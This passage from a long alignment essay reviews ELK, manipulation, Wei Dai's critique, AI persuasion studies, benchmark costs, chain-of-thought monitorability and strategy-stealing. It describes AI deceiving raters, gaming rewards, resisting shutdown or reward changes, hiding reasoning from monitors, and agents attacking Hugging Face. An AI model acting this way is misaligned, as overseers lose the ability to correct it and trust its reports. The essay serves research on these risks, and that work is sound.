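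Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second ad, and a man watches it. Five years later, the man decides that paperclips are great and devotes his time to making them. When he reviews his reasoning, he finds nothing wrong with it. An AI that judges outcomes by what he concludes after long thought would count this as a success and help him make more.

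This approach relies on the manipulation being rare rather than on the AI detecting it. It is rare because it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully. Before the man saw the ad, he could have watched any of many ads, and he had no strong preference among them. So the AI can consider all the future versions of him whose lives look equally good to him now. If one ad in a thousand would turn him into a paperclip enthusiast, 999 of these versions think a world full of paperclips is pretty bad and one thinks it is wonderful. The AI should side with the 999, and neither it nor the man has to understand how the ad worked.

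This remedy has several gaps, most of which Christiano and colleagues point out themselves. It is simplest when the AI is choosing among its own actions, because the AI already predicts the consequences of each one. To deal with the marketer, the AI must also consider what the marketer might have done instead, and it may be unable to answer such questions. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this problem will remain open even after someone solves narrow elicitation.

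The AI also needs to be roughly as sophisticated as the attacker. If it has no idea that an attacker might exist, it can't defend the man against one. More likely, it will know that somebody may be trying to influence him but won't be able to work out how. Christiano and colleagues hope that rough reasoning about the attack would then come with equally rough reasoning about the alternatives. They call this plausible but far from certain.

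The AI itself could also manipulate people. If it scores well whenever future people are pleased with the result, making them easy to please may take less effort than doing what they wanted. The proposed solution is to have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI gains nothing by winning over the people in the future being judged. But the judges may have different preferences from anyone who lives in that future.

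The unusual conclusion is sometimes the right one. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in 990 of 1,000 possible atmospheres and stay sane only in the ten that most resemble the air they are used to. Averaging people's conclusions across all 1,000 would favor those who have lost their minds. Christiano and colleagues therefore let the AI overrule the average when it has a good argument that one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. They don't let it trust whatever would have happened by default, because the default may include manipulation by someone else.

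Averaging would also fail if the bad influence were common, which could happen without anyone designing it. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If most AI advisers had picked up the same bad moral argument from similar training data, people would hear it in nearly every future the AI considered, and averaging over those futures would favor it. An aligned design and its benchmark could both spread the argument without trying to manipulate anybody.

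Christiano and colleagues describe averaging as their current best guess. They claim only that it is plausible enough that researchers shouldn't reject a solution to ELK just because it can't recognize subtle manipulation. That claim seems fair, but it doesn't provide a working defense against the paperclip ad.

### Handing the hard questions to future selves

The plan to leave hard questions for later has an outline too. Suppose researchers have solved ELK, and an AI is comparing many possible actions:

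1. The AI predicts the possible futures. Most of them contain people the user could hand decisions to, including versions of the user one day from now.
2. The user asks questions about these people and picks a favorite, H₁. A version who got dinner, for instance, would usually beat one who missed it.
3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick from the same set of futures. That person is H₂, who picks H₃, and so on.
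4. After a long series of such choices, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person would like.

Each person only has to judge what happens over about a day, but people late in the series may understand things the first could not. The AI mainly has to keep people safe, gain influence that could serve many purposes, and let them decide later how to use that influence, so it doesn't need to predict their opinions in detail.

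Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on the people in it being basically reasonable, and that small errors at each step could derail the whole process. Suppose each daily choice carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent wrong turn. The chance of avoiding one for a year would be 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%, and for ten years about 3%. Real life is more forgiving because people notice and correct many of their mistakes. The calculation mostly shows how much the scheme depends on their continuing to do so.

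Christiano and colleagues reply that people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and trust that future person with the next choices. In their view, whether this chain leads somewhere good is basically the same question with or without AI. Similarly, they regard people gradually losing their judgment in an unfamiliar environment as a general challenge that humanity will face if technology changes fast enough, rather than "a problem with alignment per se".

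This reply compares the aligned design with a world that has no AI, rather than with the unaligned benchmark. It shows that delegation need not introduce a new kind of error, but the same question can have a different answer when circumstances change. If powerful AI brought centuries of technological change in a few years, people would have less time to notice that something was wrong and fewer familiar situations to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the AI could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. Those precautions would be sensible, but people would then not be facing quite the same question as they would without AI.

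### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, thinks researchers should worry much more about the humans. In a passage on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, he asks readers to think of a human as "a really badly designed AI". He says nobody understands its architecture, it is confused about its own values, and it is safe only in the sense that it has passed some tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

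Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* describes how an AI with good motives could damage human values by accident. Machine learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike those in training, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable in such cases. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer them something like a video game that part of their mind can't resist. It might also sincerely try to help people who ask it for moral arguments, and produce ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

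An AI that looks hard for ways to improve the world by human standards may find cases where those standards fail. This danger would remain even if the SmartVault's cameras and reporter were perfect.

Dai also objected to Christiano's preference for corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets its users correct it and shut it down. Users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that defers to users will act on those mistakes, so it will do much worse than one that understands their real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. Dai expected the gap to be widest where unaligned AIs can exploit human errors.

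Part of Christiano's answer is that his *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* defines alignment only by an AI's motives. The definition leaves out the problem of figuring out what is right, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes, including moral ones. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this by the more specific term "intent alignment". He had originally defended the narrow definition partly by arguing that the problems it leaves out are much less urgent. When Dai objected, Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities and said he shouldn't have put it that way. He didn't think it was obvious that alignment deserved higher priority, although he had estimated that work on Dai's problems was about ten times less cost-effective.

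The definition establishes that researchers can study an AI's motives separately from its users' mistakes, but it can't show that those mistakes are less dangerous. The line between motives and mistakes is also unclear. Another critic asked about an AI that infers what a person wants from their behavior and gets it completely wrong. The AI is arguably still trying to do what the person wants, but at some point such an error becomes hard to distinguish from pursuing an unrelated goal.

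Christiano also disputed what it means to respect a user's preferences. He had in mind something closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to an instruction like "start a car company". He meant the preferences that users would have on reflection, so the AI needn't copy a foolish plan. Dai suspected him of using narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions described a step in training, not the AI that people would finally use.

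Dai then asked whether an AI that goes by what its user would want on reflection might resist being turned off because it concludes that the user would want it to keep running. Christiano thinks "staying in control" must itself mean what the user would mean by it on reflection, and that an AI that understands people well and has well-calibrated beliefs should be right about this on average.

An AI that follows people's stated wishes passes on their mistakes, while one that follows what they would want after reflection adds its own mistakes about what that would be. Christiano accepts Dai's point that good motives don't guarantee a good outcome. He also worries that AI will give people new opportunities to spoil the long-term future, for example by handing their resources to an unaligned AI because they mistakenly think it is a good idea.

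Dai has not shown that another design would do better. An AI that pursued people's true values directly would have to know what those values are, and nobody can specify them. More reflection may not help either. One commenter told Dai that gut feelings are often the better safety check, because someone reasoning from a grand theory of society may conclude that a whole class of people should be killed, even though their gut feeling is that this is wrong.

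Rohin Shah was more hopeful about part of the problem. He expected a well-motivated AI to realize that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai agreed that realizing this is easy but thought that helping is much harder. He also asked how the AI could tell which actions are high-impact before it knows what people value. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation by other AIs, because the defending AI would probably have to be very competent from the start.

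### How far AI can move people's judgment

Most of this debate took place between 2018 and 2021, when there was little evidence that AI could out-argue anyone, but there is now a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

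Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary crowd workers moved people's ratings by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13. The debaters, who included four world champions, had less effect than the AI even though they had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. When they came back after practicing against the AI, they moved ratings by 9.7 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal at first, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

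The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the experimenters restricted it to messages of human length at human writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing an AI down would be a simple safeguard, but it would also make the AI less useful for many other tasks. Under Christiano's test, a design with this safeguard might well lose to the benchmark because it would be uncompetitive.

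People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. We can't tell from the experiments which false claims the AI knew were false. A solution to ELK could expose those, but not the ones the AI mistakenly believed.

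*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to the paperclip ad. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have the open conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that the large effects in studies have not translated into real-world persuasion.

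The small covert effect is reassuring about one kind of manipulation. It is less reassuring about the paperclip ad, because that attacker could foresee the effects of many possible messages years in advance and pick the one that worked. It also doesn't remove Dai's worry about persuasive but mistaken moral arguments. In his example, people choose to ask the AI for help with a hard question, and open conversations like these have the large effects.

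In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An aligned adviser would stick to persuasion. But if, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, people can't tell good claims from bad ones, being able to inspect the reasons protects them less than it should.

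The effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This somewhat supports the plan to delegate to future selves, since it suggests that people drift back toward their earlier views after a single conversation. It is less reassuring about people who consult an AI every day, or who make a decision they can't undo while the effect is strong. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the first gifts had already been made.

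## When the rival is built differently from the one assumed

In the paper test, the breaker can suppose almost anything about how a trained model works inside. For example, the SmartVault's predictor might reason with a Bayes net, and its reporter might have learned to imitate a human. But the breaker can't change how the developer trains the rival, because the unaligned benchmark fixes that in advance, along with what the rival costs, what data it learns from and where people can inspect its work. If the AI that a careless developer actually builds differs in these respects, the test can give the wrong result for a design even though the builder and the breaker have both reasoned correctly.

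Christiano has to specify how the unaligned benchmark is trained, because judging whether a design is competitive requires knowing what it competes with. In 2018 he wrote that he kept a few standard benchmarks in mind and was describing one of them, and he admitted that his way of training its predictive model wasn't a good one.

### The 2018 benchmark and the systems of 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 start as language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that experiments in mid-2023 convinced him that pretrained models could learn, at scale, to form their own chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning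 that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Three years later, he writes, such models can operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects.

| | 2018 benchmark | Leading systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predicts camera images from a record of the AI's own actions and observations | Predicts text, most of it written by people |
| Scoring | A model of how people rate predicted videos | Models of how people rate the AI's work, plus automatic checks such as software tests |
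| Choice of actions | A tree search through predicted futures | The language model itself, usually after written reasoning |
| Contact with the world | Cameras and motors | Computers, software tools and other AI agents |

Christiano's main failure story, in which the AI arranges good appearances because people can only score appearances, also fits pretrained models well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) retells it for pretrained models that developers fine-tune on human ratings. One of the paper's examples resembles a small version of the SmartVault. Experimenters used human ratings to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, but it learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to have a grip.

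In the 2018 benchmark, the deception came from the search, whereas Ngo and his co-authors expect a language model to deceive by using what it knows about its own situation. A model that can predict which mistakes its raters will notice can avoid those and cheat where they won't notice. Punishing the cheating that people catch may teach it to cheat more subtly.

The worry about strange inputs to the reward model also still applies. Language models have learned to write text that the reward model scores very highly but people consider bad. Developers can limit this by penalizing a model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. The 2018 benchmark had no pretrained version, so it had no equivalent safeguard.

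Christiano's concern about networks with the wrong goals now takes a different form. The 2018 benchmark separated knowledge of the world from the scoring of outcomes, whereas a language model can combine both in one network. Ngo and colleagues argue that such a network can still plan toward its own goals. They also point out that when the two parts are separate and the scoring is biased, a better model of the world can do harm by making the AI more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

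The leading systems of 2026 don't normally choose their actions by searching through predicted videos, as some stories assume. They try something, look at the result and try again, and most of the pressure toward high scores comes from training on what they did. Developers therefore no longer have a list of predicted futures to check one by one with an honest reporter.

The ELK argument also loses one of its firmest steps, that the AI must have represented the theft in order to predict the video. A language model that acts without first predicting the camera's view may not have represented the theft, since it may have learned that a certain kind of action scores well without working out why. The breaker can still suppose that the model knows about the theft, but now has to argue for this because it no longer follows from how the system works.

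### Three ways the wrong benchmark can mislead

If the benchmark differs from the real rival, a developer may accept a design that will lose to a cheaper system, or researchers may reject a design for losing to a rival nobody builds. The comparison can also miss a danger that exists only in the new kind of system.

**A cheaper rival.** Suppose a task costs $100 with the unaligned benchmark and $110 with the aligned design. The overhead is 1.1, which most developers could live with. A new kind of system then cuts the rival's cost 13-fold in a year. The aligned design is a modification of the old method and gains nothing. The rival now does the task for $7.69, the aligned design still needs $110, and the overhead is

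1.1 × 13 = 14.3

If the rival's cost fell at a steady rate, the overhead would pass 2 after about 12 weeks.

The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

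The rate varies widely. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the overhead in the example would reach 5.2 after a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

These prices are for running models, not training them, and they include savings that an aligned design would probably share, such as cheaper chips. The overhead grows by the ratio of the rival's fall in cost to the aligned design's. If the rival's cost falls 13-fold and the aligned design's falls 6.5-fold, the overhead doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. An overhead of 14.3 is the extreme case, in which the safety method works only with a technology that everyone else has abandoned.

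A design can fall behind even if it shares every saving in computation. One reader of the Epoch article commented that real work also needs retries, checking and a person who signs off on the result, and expected these costs to fall much more slowly. Suppose the extra $10 in the example pays for human checking. After a year, computation costs $7.69 for both systems but checking still costs $10, so the aligned design costs $17.69 and the overhead is 2.3. After two years, the overhead is almost 18. Developers might instead spend their savings on larger models or harder tasks, and $10 of checking would then remain a small part of the bill. But for routine work, where customers want the same result for less money, human checking soon becomes the main expense.

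In 2018, a builder might have proposed an AI that plans by writing out its reasoning in ordinary language, so that people can read it. A breaker using the 2018 benchmark could have objected that this design was far too slow to compete, because a tree search examines possible futures much faster than any system can write about them. But written reasoning became standard a few years later because it made models more capable, and nobody had built the rival that would have beaten it.

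Christiano's case against iterated amplification carries a similar risk, because it depends on a benchmark whose learned model also predicts events off camera. If no competitor has such a model, doing without one is no competitive disadvantage. Wrongly rejecting a design for this reason is hard to notice afterwards, since nobody finds out how well the design would have worked.

A new system can bring dangers of its own, but a paper test can only cover the kinds of system that its players think of. Even tests on real models have this limitation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. Limited use inside OpenAI exposed failures that existing tests had missed, and the company suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests based on those failures, began to monitor whole sequences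 of actions, and gave users more control. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

The 2018 benchmark also acted over long periods, so a breaker could have imagined some failures of this sort. But nobody could have used it to examine what happens when an AI stops writing down its thoughts, because the benchmark never wrote its thoughts down.

### Visible reasoning as a property of one kind of system

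*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, calls AI systems that think in human language a "unique opportunity" for safety, because people or other AI systems can read the reasoning and look for an intention to misbehave. It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile. Such monitoring has proved useful in practice. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, much of what is known about a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, comes from the reasoning those agents left behind.

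The benefit depends on how language models work. An ordinary language model passes information through a fixed number of layers and then has to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. To reason for longer, it feeds the token back in at the first layer. Any sufficiently long train of thought must therefore pass through the text. The text may be incomplete or misleading, but the model needs it to solve hard problems, which gives readers some reason to think the text reflects the model's computation.

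If the SmartVault's AI worked like this, a complicated plan to swap the diamond might appear in its notes. The owner would then have some chance of catching the theft without a solution to ELK. The 2018 tree search would leave no such notes.

This property seems to be weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI regards both measures as imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are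 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

One architectural change is recurrent depth, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it uses some layers at least twice before it produces a token. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. The looped model can also think more between one written word and the next. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought, compared with earlier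 models.

How much of this comes from the looping is disputed. Pachocki replied to critics that the number of steps Astra can take before each token is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger model would also need to write less. OpenAI's finding about pretraining gives his argument some support. But if he is right, the problem is wider than the critics thought, because a developer who looped no layers would still lose visible reasoning as models grew.

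Google DeepMind researchers have proposed comparing architectures by their opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computing steps a model can complete without putting anything into readable form. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a specific measure, as part of a proposal that AI companies share how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. In the simplified example above, looping raises the depth from about 100 layers to about 200. A breaker could use such a measure to ask how well a proposed safeguard would work as depth increases, without having to guess which architecture will increase it.

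A design that relies on readable reasoning costs little extra if its rival also has to write out its reasoning, because the developer pays only for a monitor to read the text. If a rival can do the same work with less writing, the developer of the safe design must either pay more to keep the reasoning visible or give up the safeguard. Fortune (2026) notes that recurrent depth appeals to developers because it needs less computing power for each prompt, at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of advanced models. Three former OpenAI safety researchers responded in an open letter that companies should not make models harder to monitor while they still rely on monitoring for safety. Following that advice would require developers to accept a loss together, which Christiano hopes to avoid.

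Visible reasoning would never have counted as a complete solution under Christiano's worst-case standard, because it is easy to tell a plausible story in which a model writes innocent notes and does its real planning elsewhere. Events since then seem to justify that caution. Written reasoning was still worth reading, though, since an imperfect safeguard can catch a good deal while it lasts.

### Rivals that learn from experience

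Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the most dangerous future systems may resemble the human brain more than today's language models. In his account, most of the brain starts out with very little knowledge and learns throughout life. A smaller, mostly innate part supplies rewards and punishments, such as hunger, pain and the pleasure of company. A brain-like AI would have the same division. Programmers would write its reward function, and the AI would learn a model of the world, a planner and a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to.

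Byrnes describes two ways this could go wrong. The reward function may fail to capture what the programmers want. Even if it succeeds, the value function may learn something else, because the rewards fit several explanations, because the AI credits the wrong cause, or because the AI interferes with the reward signal. He expects developers to put most of their effort into the parts that learn and much less into choosing a good reward function.

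A brain-like AI would also keep learning after its release. Ngo and colleagues, like many others, assume for simplicity that training ends before deployment begins. Byrnes argues that continuous learning changes the problem, because new rewards keep arriving and can correct many earlier mistakes. But new rewards can't undo an irreversible action, and they don't teach the AI about situations it deliberately avoids. An AI that changes its own goals, or stops people from changing them, may do something irreversible long before anyone notices.

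David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating human data can take AI only so far. They expect, and welcome, agents that learn over years from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate, an exam result or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. These agents might also plan in ways that rely little on human language.

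Silver and Sutton accept that such agents could be harder to interpret and would give people fewer chances to intervene. To correct badly chosen rewards, they propose letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. In their example, if an agent started to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward function before it had used up the Earth's resources.

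In a reply the same year, Byrnes took the prospect of such agents seriously but argued that this plan does not solve the alignment problem. An agent that is rewarded for signs that a user is satisfied has a reason to produce those signs by whatever means work, including deception and pressure. If it understands that people are about to change its reward function, it also has a reason to stop them, because the change would make it worse at getting what it currently values.

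In 2018, Christiano had considered much the same remedy for faulty reward models. Correction works for mistakes that people notice and survive. An agent that plans with a model of the world can find a harmful strategy without trying it, so people may see the first example too late to learn from it. Silver and Sutton are probably right that gradual correction would fix many ordinary errors, but it doesn't protect against an agent that can prevent the correction.

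New companies took up the idea around 2026. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which works on learning from experience. Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to build systems that learn how the physical world works and use that understanding to plan. In LeCun's 2022 blueprint, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores them, and the system searches for a plan with a low cost. He thinks developers can make such a system safe by building guardrails into the costs.

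These proposals are closer to the 2018 benchmark than language models are, because they use a learned model of the world, a separate score and a search for highly rated plans. If one of them succeeds, the scenarios that seemed no longer relevant would apply again, including the one in which the search finds a covert attack in its own predictions. Visible reasoning might then turn out to have been temporary. It would therefore be premature to discard the 2018 benchmark because the industry has pursued a different design for a while.

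### The case for working with known methods

Christiano defended his focus on familiar techniques in *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016). He used "prosaic AI" to mean systems that match human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build these systems with neural networks, reinforcement learning and other methods like those they already had. He considered this plausible but not certain.

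His argument is mainly about what researchers can expect to learn later. If powerful AI requires some unknown insight, that insight might also show how to align it, and people could reasonably wait. If it comes from scaling up known methods, there may be no such insight to wait for. In that case, researchers already know roughly what they will have to align, so they have no excuse for waiting. They can also work on concrete algorithms and run experiments.

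So far, the broad bet on prosaic AI has held up better than the particular benchmark. The systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained through prediction and reinforcement learning, much as the essay described, though the transformer architecture behind them appeared only in 2017. But "prosaic AI" covers both language models and the tree search of 2018, which differ in the resources they need and in how much of their working people can read. The category is a sensible guide to what researchers should study, but it is too broad to be used to estimate an overhead.

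Using several benchmarks helps, as long as researchers report the results separately. If a design has to match every benchmark, it can fail because of a single unrealistic one. If it only has to match one, it may still fall short of the others. A developer would learn more from separate results, such as that a method costs 10% extra for an ordinary language model, three times as much for a looped one, and doesn't work at all for an agent that learns continuously.

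Researchers can also define a design as a modification of whatever rival exists. In ELK, for example, the builder attaches a reporter to an existing predictor. If the predictor comes to need 13 times less compute, the modified version should keep most of that reduction. Its relative overhead then grows only if the reporter's compute doesn't fall too. This is the best available protection against a rival that needs less compute, but it works only if the new system still has something a reporter can attach to.

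Christiano's other defense is that very simple worst cases carry over from one kind of AI to another. The SmartVault counterexample needs little more than an AI that knows something people don't and a training method that relies on human answers. A language model can meet both conditions, and so can Silver and Sutton's agent insofar as it learns from users' approval. If a method can't rule out the human simulator in such a simple setting, there's no obvious reason to expect it to do better in a complicated one. Ngo and colleagues similarly expect their analysis of language models to apply, with some changes, to systems that plan with a learned model of the world, though they don't carry out the analysis for those systems.

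The transfer has limits. Byrnes's brain-like AI would get its rewards from code that programmers had written, so a counterexample about mistaken human labels would need a new version. A method that survives every simple case could also still fail on a system that learns continuously or works in a team. Estimates of overhead don't transfer at all, because a developer can't work out from a Bayes net in an imaginary vault how much extra computation an honest reporter would need in a looped transformer. Developers would have to measure the overhead again for each new kind of rival, and the measurement may not stay accurate for long if prices keep falling at anything like the recent rate.

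## Whether keeping up with unaligned AI is enough for a good outcome

If the overhead is 1.01, an aligned AI costs about 1% more than an unaligned one to do the same job. This doesn't determine who will control the world's resources a century later. Christiano needs a further premise to conclude that equal capability leads to a good future, and he named and examined it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019).

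He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go to things humans like, on average across possible outcomes. To argue for this, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 parties should do equally well, and humans keep their 99%.

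The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it. Money and computers are fairly flexible, while a factory that can only make paperclips is not. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can build the factory at once, but humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need influence that is useful for many goals.

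### Jessica Taylor's result on coalitions

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a prize of size 1. A player's share is never negative and can depend on everyone's actions and on facts about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions also swaps their shares, so that no player starts with an advantage.

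Taylor proved that a coalition can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown facts are, if it contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows everyone else's policies. Here k is any whole number greater than 1.

The proof is easiest to see with one AI and 99 humans, so that k is 100. The AI's policy may involve chance, such as choosing one action 70% of the time and another 30%. Each human adopts the same policy but makes its random choices independently. By symmetry, all 100 players then have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100 and the humans together expect 99/100. If the minority has several members, the majority splits into teams of that size, and each team copies the minority's joint policy. Any players left over can do anything.

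Because of those leftover players, the theorem doesn't guarantee every majority a share in proportion to its size. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and whoever chose the less popular color splits the prize. Two of them form a team and always choose one of each color. If the other three all choose blue, the team's red player wins everything. If they split two to one, the less popular color has one player from each side, and each side gets half. The three players outside the team are three-fifths of the group, but they can't get more than half the prize, which is the share the theorem guarantees them.

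In other symmetric games, a majority can take nearly everything. Taylor's example rewards players who choose the most popular of many possible actions. If the majority secretly picks one of 1,000 actions at random, an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it. So no strategy protects a minority in every game. Christiano likewise points out that a large human majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can often stop the minority instead.

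### From the game to the world

The theorem assumes symmetry, which people doubt holds in the real world. Christiano's argument for symmetry starts from the claim that the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much weight different preferences carry. He thinks present decisions barely affect what is possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars, and colonizing space a few decades earlier would matter little when astronomical events take billions of years. So unless people today cause extinction, they mainly affect how much weight each set of preferences gets.

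Much of an AI's influence comes from resources, and gathering resources is the easiest kind of strategy to copy. An aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and use the profits for different goals. Other strategies are harder to copy. For example, a faction in a parliament might exploit an obscure rule that happens to favor only its own values.

Jessica Taylor raises the related difficulty that the best way to gain resources depends on a player's position and existing resources, so copying a rival's exact actions would often be useless. The player would have to copy the rival's method for turning a situation into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to infer that method from the rival's behavior. Competitiveness helps, because the assumption requires only that a good analogous strategy exist, and an aligned AI about as capable as its rival might work one out without observing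 the rival.

How unaligned AI came to have its 1% also matters. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the fact that humanity has all the power today. If people don't want to give any of it up permanently, an AI can gain a share only after they make a mistake. The symmetry argument concerns what happens after that mistake.

### Eleven ways the symmetry could break

Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for the assumption, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. Researchers who look only for capability gaps between an aligned design and its benchmark would miss most of these.

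Comparisons with an unaligned benchmark would reveal the failure Christiano considers most important, which is a failure of alignment itself. If people can build very smart AI but can't choose its goals, and such AI always tries to make paperclips, then building one is an excellent strategy for anyone who likes paperclips, and people with other goals can't copy it. Christiano's paper test would detect this problem because every proposed design would turn out to be either misaligned or weaker than the benchmark.

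Two other failures arise because humans need protection. An AI that serves a living person has to keep that person alive, so a rival can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or destroy ecosystems. The rival could also change what the AI is trying to do by manipulating the person. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with others, but many would refuse. Humans might instead have the advantage, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure that people can attack. An ordinary capability test would miss all this, since two AIs can be equally good at designing chips even if only one has somebody to protect. A breaker could catch it by making the user's defense part of the task and counting the resources it requires as overhead.

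Some values may spread more easily than others even if every AI is equally capable. It might be easier to persuade people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to pursue something subtler. Institutions could have a similar bias if large organizations work much better when they pursue measurable, short-term goals. Values also change between generations. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make his descendants share them. Christiano worries about this last case perhaps ten times less than about other kinds of value drift, partly because he thinks people who inherited the world from earlier generations should be willing to pass it on. A capability comparison would not reveal any of these problems, because the advantage comes from how people and institutions respond.

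Threats are also hard to copy. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% can't usefully make the same threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out. Christiano had no strong view about how serious this problem is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a more general result about bargaining. In its model, a bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed. For humans, this can be less than they had before AI, for instance because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy.

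An agent that doesn't mind destroying the world can also use profitable technologies that others consider too risky. Christiano doubted that this would matter much, since causing extinction on purpose seemed easier than causing it by accident. In both cases the agent gains from what it is willing to do, so testing what each AI is able to do won't reveal the problem.

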